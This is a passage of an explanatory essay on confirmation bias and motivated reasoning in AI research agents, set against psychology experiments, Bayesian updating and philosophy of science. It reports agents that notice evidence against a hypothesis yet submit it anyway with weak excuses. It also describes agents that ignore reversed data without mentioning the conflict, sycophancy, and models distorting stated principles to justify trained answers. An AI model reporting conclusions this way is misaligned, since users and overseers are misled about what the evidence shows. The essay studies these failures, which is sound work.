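# Can an AI reasoner be built to hold its theories lightly? Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in AI systems

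## Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and how a language model forms an opinion

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach, whether or not the reasoner already believes it. Psychologists have documented both in people, including scientists. Both now matter for AI too, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to do analysis that used to need a trained person. An AI research agent, often called an AI scientist, is a language model that uses software tools to run analyses or experiments and reports conclusions. It is an open question whether engineers can build one that favours its own hypotheses less than people favour theirs.

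### A contradiction noticed and then dropped

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, asked agents to identify unknown molecules from their spectra. In one run, the agent, built on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured an isopropyl ester and used a tool to simulate its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three, and the agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". In its final message, it still submitted the isopropyl ester, writing that simulations can have errors and listing four measurements in support.

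The excuse is weak because, although a simulation can misplace a signal, the number of hydrogens in a candidate follows from its structure. The list of supporting evidence is also weak. The first item was a signal split into four lines, which usually indicates a hydrogen next to one methyl group. In an isopropyl group, that hydrogen is next to two methyl groups and should give seven lines. The other items (a dimethylamino group, four hydrogens on a benzene ring, a carbonyl carbon) fit many other molecules.

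Bias can enter such an analysis early, when the reasoner chooses what to test. This agent did choose a test that its preferred hypothesis could fail, but in another run from the same collection, the agent inferred several chemical groups from one spectrum and moved on without testing any of them. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a related habit in eleven language models, which often proposed tests that would confirm their hypothesis. Bias can also enter when the reasoner interprets the result, as when the ester agent attributed a mismatch to the simulator. It can affect how the reasoner weighs rival hypotheses. One agent retrieved twenty candidate structures, including the correct one, and then guessed at structures one by one without using the list. Bias can also affect how the reasoner checks its own argument. An agent running on the older model GPT-4o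 mistook a folder for a file, later blamed a crash on the heating rate in its simulation, and never revised any of its six hypotheses.

Ríos-García and colleagues picked these runs to illustrate failures, and a single run cannot show whether an agent is biased or just weak at chemistry. A cleaner method is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes too. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this with newer models. They asked which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a dataset from human tendon. Then they deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as the only option left.

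That answer was true, and elimination is a reasonable way to answer a forced-choice question. The agents' answers to the reversed version are harder to defend. Zhang and Li swapped the measurements of PECAM1 with those of another gene, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. In eleven of sixteen runs the agents still answered PECAM1. Over all 18 questions of this kind, the Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs. Zhang and Li acknowledge that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology. But a scientist would normally mention that distrust, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Neither team gave its tasks to people, so the cases don't show whether a chemist or biologist would do better.

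### A belief is enough for one bias, a wish drives the other

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, describes the bias as unwitting selectivity in how people gather and use evidence. Someone with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case without noticing, unlike a lawyer, who does it on purpose. Nickerson considers it well documented that people favour a hypothesis even when they don't care what the answer is. One reason is that they consider only that hypothesis, so an observation it predicts feels like support even if every rival predicts the same thing. The dimethylamino group in the ester case is an observation of this kind.

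*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. This includes a wish to be accurate, which often makes people think more carefully, and a "directional" wish to reach a particular conclusion. The term motivated reasoning now usually refers to the directional kind. Kunda argues that people need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer before they can believe what they want to believe. They search memory for facts and rules that support the desired conclusion, and draw it only if they find enough. For example, a student who wants to believe in future academic success may recall past successes more readily than failures. The search feels objective because the student doesn't notice that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

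Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning can each occur without the other. Nickerson mentions the hypochondriac, who suspects an illness and so notices every bodily signal that fits it, but hardly wishes to be ill. An analyst whose bonus depends on a drug may doubt that it works and still reason toward the verdict that it does. In ordinary data the two are difficult to separate. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s argued that every apparent demonstration of motivated reasoning could equally reflect what people already expected. Experiments on AI systems are ambiguous in the same way.

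The distinction between confirmation bias and motivated reasoning also shows why a program would not be impartial just because it had no career or pride to protect. That would remove one source of motivated reasoning, but it would not reduce confirmation bias.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and after each prediction they adjust the numbers slightly to make the token that came next in the text more probable. If a writer was arguing for one side, the best prediction is more of the same argument.

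Two more stages of training turn this predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when a grader scores them highly. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer.

In a small experiment reported in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write 16 responses to each prompt in a training set. They scored all 16 and labelled the best "chosen" and the worst "rejected". A training algorithm then adjusted the model to make responses like the chosen one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. They went through the whole set ten times, with new responses each time, and the average score rose to or near its maximum. Commercial developers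 work at a far larger scale and use other algorithms, but they also raise the probability of responses that score well.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. The method has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. The model produces each token from all the text before it, so a guess in the second line of its chain of thought becomes part of the input for every later line.

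### What "belief" can mean for a model

A researcher has to identify a model's belief before claiming that the model favours it. The simplest choice is the probability the model states when asked. Another is the answer it picks when it has to choose, which can differ from what the stated probability suggests. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from rules that have exceptions, reports that several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but, on the same turn, still answered yes when asked whether the conclusion followed. The ester agent did much the same over a few messages.

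In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) instead have a separate judge model read the text and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it expresses a belief. They chose expressed belief because it is closer to what a user sees and because models' own confidence figures are often unreliable. The measurement depends on a second model's reading, but their results held across several judges.

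A third approach is to examine the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes on while the model runs. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as the model's final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with two other methods on the same chains of thought from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. One was to cut the reasoning short and force an immediate answer, and the other was to have a different model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning model had committed to an answer. On questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer revealed the final choice near the start, well before the model reading the text could detect it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together,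 though for GPT-OSS a gap remained.

There is nothing wrong with deciding early on an easy question, but written deliberation doesn't prove that the model was still deliberating. The text did carry some information, since passages where the model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift. Probes have limits too, because they can pick up information that the model carries but does not act on. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by combining probes with direct questions. Its agents move through a grid with a key and a door, and the probes estimate where an agent thinks it is, whether it has the key and what state the door is in. The researchers then compare those estimates with what the agent does.

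With so many readings available, one may doubt that there is a single thing behind them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 differently worded requests to the model, some for a probability and some for a decision. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision the link was

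log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β are constants for each request. The formula allows a cautious request and a bold one to have different switching points, but it requires every decision to move steadily with the same z. If a model's responses were a jumble, a z inferred from some of them would fail to predict the rest. For the most capable models it predicted them well, ranking unseen responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For weaker models it did much worse.

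Smolin and Wilder also found that the probabilities capable models state are fairly good measures of z. However, a consistent model can still be biased, because it can hold one coherent belief and defend it unfairly in all 16 responses. The inferred belief also shifted as a model reasoned, so a belief may be specific to one run rather than true of the model in general.

### Where a machine's bias could come from

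The most obvious source of bias is human text, since a model that learns to continue human arguments also learns one-sided ones. It also learns many facts, which can lead it to disregard the evidence it is given. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of their questions, the share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could read the data, but familiar names seem to have kept them from using it. Zhang and Li note, however, that the codes also removed other verbal cues.

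Rewards for the final answer are a second candidate. A grader that checks only the answer gives full marks to an agent that ignored the data and remembered the result. Zhang and Li reversed datasets but left the answer key unchanged, and nearly nine times in ten, a run that followed the data scored lower than one that ignored it. They were studying benchmark scoring rather than training, but a developer who used such a score as a reward would be training agents to rely on remembered results over the data.

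When the grader is a person or another model, training may reward whatever answers the grader likes. *CogBias* (2026) lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, as one source of behaviour that looks like confirmation bias, except that the belief being favoured is the user's. Rewards can also produce something close to Kunda's wanted conclusion. Howe and Carroll trained models to prefer one kind of answer, then gave them written principles that called for the opposite. The models increasingly gave the trained answer anyway and justified it by distorting the principles. Whether or not a model has desires, training had made one conclusion likely in advance, and the models then argued for it.

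The last source is a model's commitment to what it has already written. *CogBias* also identifies this source, reporting that models attend selectively to evidence that supports their initial output. An early guess and a tendency to continue in the same direction are enough to produce the bias, even without a reward or prejudice in the training text. Of the four sources, this is the closest to the bias Nickerson describes in people who have no stake in the answer.

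### Holding a theory lightly

"Holding a theory lightly" is a figure of speech, and an engineer needs something to measure. It breaks down into three abilities.

Part of holding a theory lightly is revising it in proportion to the evidence. Strong evidence should move a belief a long way, weak evidence a little, and irrelevant changes not at all. He et al. study a characteristic failure called belief entrenchment, in which beliefs systematically drift further toward the side they already leaned to, whatever the evidence. They point out that one example can rarely reveal it, because a reasoner who ends up surer than before may have met good evidence, so the drift appears only over many questions.

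Holding a theory lightly also involves stating the best case for a rival theory, in a form that its supporters would accept. A test of this has to separate what a reasoner can do on request from what it does unprompted. Nickerson cites work in which people could give reasons against their own view when asked, but did not do so otherwise. A model could easily have the same gap.

The last is finding one's own errors. This takes more than general skill at finding errors, since a reasoner may notice a mistake in someone else's argument but miss the same mistake in its own. A fair test therefore presents the same mistake both as the reasoner's own and as someone else's.

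A model that holds its theories lightly should still keep its answer when a user replies "I think you're wrong" and offers no argument, because the evidence has barely changed. A model that drops every claim when challenged would look very open-minded in an experiment that counted only changes of mind. Zhang and Li found a version of this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of their agents, did best on their main measure of responsiveness to evidence, partly because when they removed the key data, it sometimes switched answers without reporting that anything was missing. When they gave credit only for an explicit report, every agent's score fell, to between 17 and 28%. A test of whether a model holds its theories lightly therefore needs one condition with a good counter-argument and another with bare insistence, and a model passes only if it changes its answer in response to the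 argument but not the insistence.

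## What probability theory and philosophy of science require of an open-minded reasoner

If a reasoner should give way to a good argument but not to bare insistence, it needs a standard for how far to give way. The usual one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. It starts from the prior, the probability a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and yields the posterior, the probability it should give afterward:

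posterior = prior × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose a chemist gives a theory a prior probability of 0.70 and runs a test that comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. A positive result has probability 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.68 and raises the theory's probability to 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.82. A negative result has probability 0.32 and lowers it to 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.44. By the same rule, a user's insistence gives a model no reason to change its confidence if the user would insist just as often when the model is right as when it is wrong, because the two probabilities are equal and cancel.

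Before running the test, the chemist can average the two possible posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its result: 0.68 × 0.82 + 0.32 × 0.44 = 0.70. This average always equals the prior. The first product is the probability that the theory is true and the test positive (0.56), the second is the probability that the theory is true and the test negative (0.14), and together they give the probability that the theory is true. This is called the martingale property, and it means that a rational reasoner cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its confidence on average. If the chemist does expect the test to raise their confidence on average, their confidence should already be higher.

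### What misreading does

Suppose the chemist now misreads half of the negative results as positive without noticing. Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled confirmation bias this way in *First Impressions Matter*. Their agent sometimes mistakes evidence against its favoured hypothesis for evidence in favour, then applies Bayes' rule correctly to what it thinks it saw. The chemist now reads the result as positive 84% of the time, so the average posterior is 0.84 × 0.82 + 0.16 × 0.44, or about 0.76. Anyone who knows about this habit can predict the rise. A chemist who started at 0.30 and misread half of the positive results as negative would fall to 0.21 on average. This drift away from the middle, in both directions, is belief entrenchment, which He and colleagues designed their Martingale Score to detect in language models.

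An observer who knew about the misreading could correct for it. The chemist sees a "positive" with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.7 if it is false, so seeing a "positive" justifies a belief of 0.75 in the theory, not 0.82. Rabin and Schrag show that their biased agent is overconfident in general.

More data may not correct a reasoner who misreads evidence. Suppose the theory is false and four of ten tests come out positive, which is the average for a false theory. A chemist who starts with 0.70 confidence in the theory and reads every result correctly ends at about 0.05, while one who misreads three of the six negatives as positive ends at about 0.92. In Rabin and Schrag's model, an agent can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis even with unlimited evidence.

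A reasoner can satisfy the martingale property and still handle evidence badly. A chemist who ignores the test, for example, stays at 0.70 and so satisfies the property. Drift can also occur when the evidence is read correctly. If nine in ten of the theories to which the chemist gives 0.70 are true, a correct reading of the test will raise the average belief to 0.73, because the initial 0.70 was too low. A researcher who finds drift in a model therefore still has to check whether the model misread the evidence.

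### Why a reasoner needs a prior

A machine built to avoid bias by having no initial preference among hypotheses could not learn. Suppose it will make twenty yes-or-no observations, which can come out in 2²⁰ ways, about a million. It gives every sequence the same probability. After ten yeses in a row, 1,024 sequences remain, and in exactly half of them the next observation is a yes. The machine therefore still gives the next yes a probability of one half, and would do so after any number of yeses. To learn from the first ten observations, it would have to favour some patterns over others before it began. More generally, infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, and the data alone give no grounds for choosing between theories that fit equally well.

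Giving the prior too little weight is also a mistake. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who do this and finds that their beliefs overreact to new information but are too moderate on average. For instance, a reasoner might use only the square root of its prior odds. If it gives a theory a probability of 0.70 and then sees evidence that is 1.2 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, its probability falls to 0.65, even though the evidence favours the theory. An engineer who tried to make a model open-minded by telling it to discount its first opinion could produce this error.

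A strong prior is different from a bias. A reasoner should count its prior once, but a biased reasoner counts it again whenever evidence arrives, by interpreting the evidence to fit it. Zhang and Li asked agents about the gene PECAM1 after swapping its measurements with those of PAX7. If an agent gives PECAM1 a prior of 0.999 and the swapped data favour PAX7 by 100 to 1, the agent should still answer PECAM1, but its confidence should fall to about 0.91.

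*Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) recommends treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning, then asking when it fails. This is a good way to look for causes, since relying on what one already knows usually works. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a study of agents in artificial universes, describes how a language model's scientific knowledge from training can speed up a search when it is right, but can pull the agent back to the wrong answer when an experimenter deliberately contradicts it. The study treats the role of training as a hypothesis still to be tested, because it has not yet compared the agents with an equation-finding program that lacks such knowledge.

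### Which assumption to blame

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but a scientific theory rarely supplies that probability alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that an experiment tests a theory together with assumptions about instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951. *The Denario project* (2025), a paper on AI research agents, summarises his view that statements are tested against experience together, as an interconnected web of belief, and that an unexpected observation can force a change anywhere in it.

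The agent that blamed its simulator for the mismatch with its isopropyl ester was using this freedom. Whether it was entitled to depends on how far it trusted the simulator beforehand. Suppose it gave the ester a prior of 0.70. Suppose also that a reliable simulator always matches the right molecule and matches a wrong one 10% of the time, while an unreliable simulator matches half the time in either case. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs in the ester:

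| Prior trust in the simulator | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

An agent with little trust in the simulator can reasonably still consider the ester plausible after a mismatch, but then a match should have raised its confidence only slightly. An agent applies a double standard if it trusts the simulator after a match and doubts it after a mismatch, which gives posteriors of 0.94 and 0.45 respectively. The average posterior is then 0.80 if trust of 0.9 was appropriate and 0.75 if 0.5 was. Both are above the prior of 0.70, which violates the martingale property. Bayes' rule leaves open how far to trust a simulator, but it requires the reasoner to apply the same level of trust to welcome and unwelcome results. An engineer can enforce this by making an agent record its trust before it runs the tool.

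### Theories nobody has thought of

A reasoner can also fail because the true theory is missing from its list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In a 2006 book, he argued that scientists, including those who studied heredity in the nineteenth century, have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had while failing to imagine others that the same evidence supported equally well.

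Bayes' rule can make this worse by producing false certainty. Suppose a reasoner considers only two theories, one predicting positive results 80% of the time and the other 40%. The true rate is 65%, and 130 of 200 tests come out positive. The odds shift by a factor of about 500,000 toward the 80% theory, although it is wrong. That theory predicts about 160 positives, and chance would rarely take the number below 145. The reasoner could notice the problem by checking for this mismatch, but the check wouldn't supply the missing theory.

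The robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, expressed competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to discriminate among them, carried these out with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Ross King, who led the work on Adam, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that machines are good at tracking probabilities over very large sets of hypotheses. He also writes that nobody has yet solved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers never specified. The Scientist AI proposal faces the same difficulty because it also relies on considering many theories at once.

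Considering even a few theories is better than considering only one. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) compares two kinds of simulated agent on a simplified version of an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. The phlogiston theory held that burning releases a substance, so a burnt solid should lose mass, while the oxygen theory held that burning absorbs one, so the solid should gain mass. A "pluralist" agent kept separate predictions for each theory and a probability for each theory as a whole. A "monist" agent kept one set of predictions and adjusted it.

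Hallgren and colleagues first gave sixteen pluralists evidence of mass loss, then switched to evidence of mass gain. The agents were uncertain for a time before moving to the oxygen theory. Monists only shift their estimates, so nothing in their beliefs corresponds to a change of explanation. The pluralists also scored each theory on its prediction before updating it on the result, so a theory got no credit for fitting a surprise afterward. However, the researchers supplied both theories, and the agents could not invent a third.

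### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

*Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people who both follow Bayes' rule can see the same evidence and move further apart, if they differ about something else that affects what the evidence means. Suppose two doctors each give a new drug a 50% chance of working, and then learn that its maker stopped the trial early. One believes that this company stops trials four times as often for drugs that work as for drugs that don't, and moves to 80%. The other believes the reverse and moves to 20%. Their disagreement alone doesn't show that either is biased. To find out, an investigator would have to examine their beliefs about the company.

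Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, describe a less defensible way for two agents to move apart after seeing the same sequence of evidence. Some of the evidence in their model is ambiguous. An agent uses its current belief to interpret an ambiguous item, and later treats that interpretation as the evidence. It therefore counts its prior twice, which can lead the two agents to diverge. They find this procedure approximately optimal for an agent that has to interpret ambiguous evidence and cares much more about the near future than the distant future.

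Some AI research agents may have a similar problem. The scaffold, the program that prompts the model and runs its tools, may save space by replacing raw results with the model's own summaries. The model then reasons from its interpretations instead of the results. Storage is cheap, so a designer can keep the original results and have the agent reread them before it draws a conclusion.

### The case for stubbornness

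All of this assumes that an ideal reasoner's beliefs always match the current evidence. Several philosophers have argued that science would suffer if everyone reasoned this way. Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, thought that a research programme has a core of claims, which scientists may protect for a time by changing other assumptions. A new theory usually conflicts with some data, and would be abandoned at once if nobody defended it.

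The history of astronomy shows the benefit and the risk of protecting a theory from contrary evidence. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers suspected an unknown planet rather than an error in the theory, and they found Neptune in 1846. They later tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Lakatos's test was whether a protective change predicts something new that turns out to be true, as the proposal that led to Neptune did. The ester agent's remark that simulations can have errors made no prediction, so Lakatos's argument does not justify it.

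Thomas Kuhn argued that if all scientists used the same rule to weigh the same evidence, they would all change theories at the same moment, and nobody would be left to develop the alternative. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with an imaginary case in which, at noon one day in 1787, an experiment lowers the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49 and every rational chemist in Europe abandons it. With the evidence so evenly balanced, a sensible planner would have kept some chemists working on each theory. Kitcher also points to continental drift, which a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, went on developing in the 1920s and 1930s even though physicists' calculations seemed to rule it out.

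Kitcher works out when dividing the work pays. Suppose N scientists can use two methods, and the chance that method i succeeds with n people is pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). Here pᵢ is the most the method could ever achieve, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one method can succeed, the best number to put on the stronger method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

With 100 scientists, k = 0.05, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, about 57 should use the stronger method and 43 the weaker. The chance of success is then about 83%, compared with 60% if everyone picks the method that looks better. With only ten scientists, all ten should use the stronger method. Splitting the group improves the chance of success when there are many scientists, when extra scientists soon stop adding much, or when the methods are similarly promising.

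None of this requires biased beliefs, since scientists could agree that a theory is probably false while some of them work on it anyway. Kitcher considers this reply and answers that someone who only wants true beliefs for themselves has no reason to work on the weaker theory, though a scientist who cares about what the community will eventually learn does.

Self-interest could also spread scientists across different ideas. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* explains Kitcher's argument that scientists who seek personal credit will often choose neglected but plausible ideas, where they have more chance of being first. Ryan Muldoon and a co-author dispute this in the project description *Division of Cognitive Labor*, arguing that slightly weakening two of the assumptions changes how such models behave, so we can't rely on credit for priority to divide the work well.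 Their criticism doesn't affect the calculation of the best division.

### When stubborn groups learn better

In Kitcher's example, a planner knows how promising each method is. In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, scientists have to learn this by trying the methods. Each scientist faces two slot machines, or "arms", which stand for two methods and pay out at unknown rates. In each round, everyone plays the arm that currently looks better to them and shares the results with some or all of the others. The group fails if an early run of bad luck turns everyone against the better arm, because then nobody plays it or discovers the mistake.

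Zollman found that groups avoid this trap more often if their members see only some of the results or start with extreme beliefs. Temporary disagreement helps the group, but the two together keep it divided for too long. Zollman concludes that the combination does worse than either alone, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*.

*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) adds confirmation bias to this kind of model. The two arms are hard to tell apart because one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. Each agent plays its preferred arm 1,000 times per round. An agent always learns from its own results, but it accepts another agent's results with probability λᵗ, where λ is the probability it assigned to those results and t is the strength of the bias. When t = 0, it accepts everything. When λ = 0.1, it accepts the results 56% of the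 time at t = 0.25 and 18% of the time at t = 0.75.

Over 1,000 simulated groups per setting, a stronger bias led more groups to agree on the better arm. It took longer to persuade agents who preferred that arm to abandon it, so the group kept testing both. Bias also slowed agreement, which all unbiased groups reached within 10,000 rounds but a few groups at t = 0.75 had not reached after 30,000. The benefit depends on agents having some chance of accepting any result. When Gabriel and O'Connor made them reject improbable results outright, some groups split permanently.

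The finding is less relevant to confirmation bias than it looks, because agents judge each result by how probable its exact score is. Any exact score out of 1,000 is improbable. For an arm that pays half the time, even the most likely score has a chance of only about 2.5%. At t = 0.5, an agent therefore ignores even a perfectly expected result at least 84% of the time. Much of the modelled confirmation bias is thus a general tendency to ignore results, which slows the group down as poor communication would. A related version of the bias, in which agents consider only which arm a result favours, also improves group accuracy, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the use of exact scores.

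There are reasons to be cautious about applying such models. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) challenges Zollman's result about communication and argues that cutting links between researchers is poor general advice. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether their result applies to real human groups. Bias is also only one way to keep a group considering several options. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors known to help groups solve problems, from sparse networks to errors in transmission, do so by temporarily preserving different solutions.

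### When bias pays a single learner

Confirmation bias can even help an agent on its own, under narrower conditions. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an agent that chooses between two arms and then sees the reward from both. It keeps an estimate V of each arm's value, and after a reward R it changes V by α × (R − V), where α is the learning rate. A confirmatory agent uses a higher α when the arm it chose does better than expected or the other arm does worse, and a lower α in the opposite cases.

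When the agents always picked the arm with the higher estimate, one that averaged past payouts earned about 0.2% more than one with this bias. When their choices were partly random, the biased agent earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than the averaging agent, depending on the amount of randomness. With arms that paid 65% and 35% of the time, a moderately biased agent overvalued the better arm, at about 0.8, and undervalued the worse one. The exaggerated gap made it less likely to pick the worse arm by accident.

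A severe bias did harm. Beyond a critical ratio of the two learning rates, an agent that wrongly prefers the worse arm can remain stuck with it. For an agent that always picks the higher estimate, Lefebvre and colleagues derive the ratio

√[(1/p₋ − 1) ÷ (1/p₊ − 1)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the payout rates of the better and worse arms. For 65% and 35% it is about 1.9. The closer the arms, the less bias an agent can afford.

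In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) gave a similar rule to groups in which every agent saw the others' choices and rewards. When the learning rate was three times as high for confirming outcomes, biased agents collected more reward than unbiased ones in most conditions. The exceptions were groups of fewer than four when both arms gave high rewards, and lone agents when rewards were middling. When the learning rate was nine times as high, the bias helped agents in the high-reward setting only once groups reached roughly four to six members. Strong bias in that setting could also leave small groups polarised.

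These results are a weak argument for building bias into a scientific reasoner. The agents earn rewards through their choices, and exaggerated estimates make them less likely to pick the worse option by random error. A program doesn't need that protection because it can compare two estimates exactly. A scientist also has to report the estimates, and reporting 0.8 is wrong when the true rate is 0.65.

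### Many copies of one model

Kuhn's worry about scientists who share one rule applies almost literally to copies of one language model. King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems. If they are copies, they have the same training and much the same priors. Random sampling of words gives them different chains of thought, but they still tend to favour the same hypotheses.

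The simulations suggest that copies need not all do the same thing, because most of the agents were copies. Gabriel and O'Connor's agents followed identical rules and differed only in their random starting beliefs and the results they saw. In another experiment by Hallgren and colleagues, sixteen pluralist agents started with equal belief in both theories of combustion. Eight observed how much gas the reaction absorbed, and eight observed the change in mass. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups settled on oxygen, which was correct in that simulation.

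A laboratory could therefore produce useful disagreement on purpose by giving copies different data, letting them work separately before they pool their conclusions, or adding some randomness to what they adopt from each other. In *Better than Best*, simulated agents who picked at random among solutions better than their own could outperform agents who always copied the best one. The laboratory could also assign copies to theories in the proportions Kitcher's formula gives. A copy can work hard on a theory while reporting only a 0.3 probability that it is true, and it has no career to lose if the theory fails.

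The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that inquiry aimed at a predetermined conclusion can make a group more reliable even when it harms the individual's own thinking. *How should we live our intellectual lives* adds that debate among strongly biased people can polarise them, and recommends open-minded judges or moderators. With AI systems, a separate copy could be assigned to argue for each theory and another to judge. But the judge would share the advocates' training, so it might also share their mistakes.

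Assignment does not help with a theory that none of the copies proposes. Suppose each of ten independent researchers has a 20% chance of overlooking the right hypothesis. The chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten million. But if ten copies would all overlook it for the same reason, a gap in their shared training, the chance stays at 20%, and adding a thousand more copies would not reduce it.

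## What experiments on people show about the bias and its remedies

Most people also overlook the right hypothesis in the best-known experiment on confirmation bias. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule and asked them to find it. The students wrote other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set obeyed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers must be in increasing order, but 2, 4, 6 suggests a narrower rule, such as even numbers or steps of two.

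One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard yes each time, and announced that each number was two more than the last. All four were positive tests, meaning cases that fit her hypothesis. More positive tests would also have got a yes, because the actual rule was only that the numbers rise. A negative test, meaning a case that does not fit the hypothesis, could have exposed the mistake. For example, 2-4-7 breaks her rule but would have got a yes.

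Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, and Jhaveri and colleagues count 21 who eventually found the rule. Wason also compared the sets each student tried with the reasons the student had given for them. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. Those who were right first time also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of eight compared with fewer than four.

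Some students held on to a rule after Wason had rejected it. More than half the time, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule, and several students announced the same rule again in different words. When told that the rule was not an ascending series with regular steps, one student immediately replied that the third number must exceed the second by as much as the second exceeds the first. Wason compared this to blaming a failed spell on a mistake in its wording.

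Poor memory can't explain these failures, because the students had a written record of every set and answer in front of them. The ratios are weaker evidence about why some students succeeded, because only six were right first time, and a careful student might vary the tests but succeed for some other reason.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that a preference for positive tests differs from confirmation bias. They judge a test by whether it could prove the hypothesis wrong, which depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. In this table the hypothesis is always "increasing by two".

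| Hypothesis compared with the true rule | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Increasing numbers | No | Yes (2-4-7 gets a yes) |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes (1-3-5 gets a no) | Yes (4-6-2 gets a yes) |
| Broader | Consecutive even numbers | Yes (1-3-5 gets a no) | No |
| No overlap | Decreasing numbers | Yes (every one gets a no) | Yes (9-5-1 gets a yes) |
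| Identical | Increasing by two | No | No |

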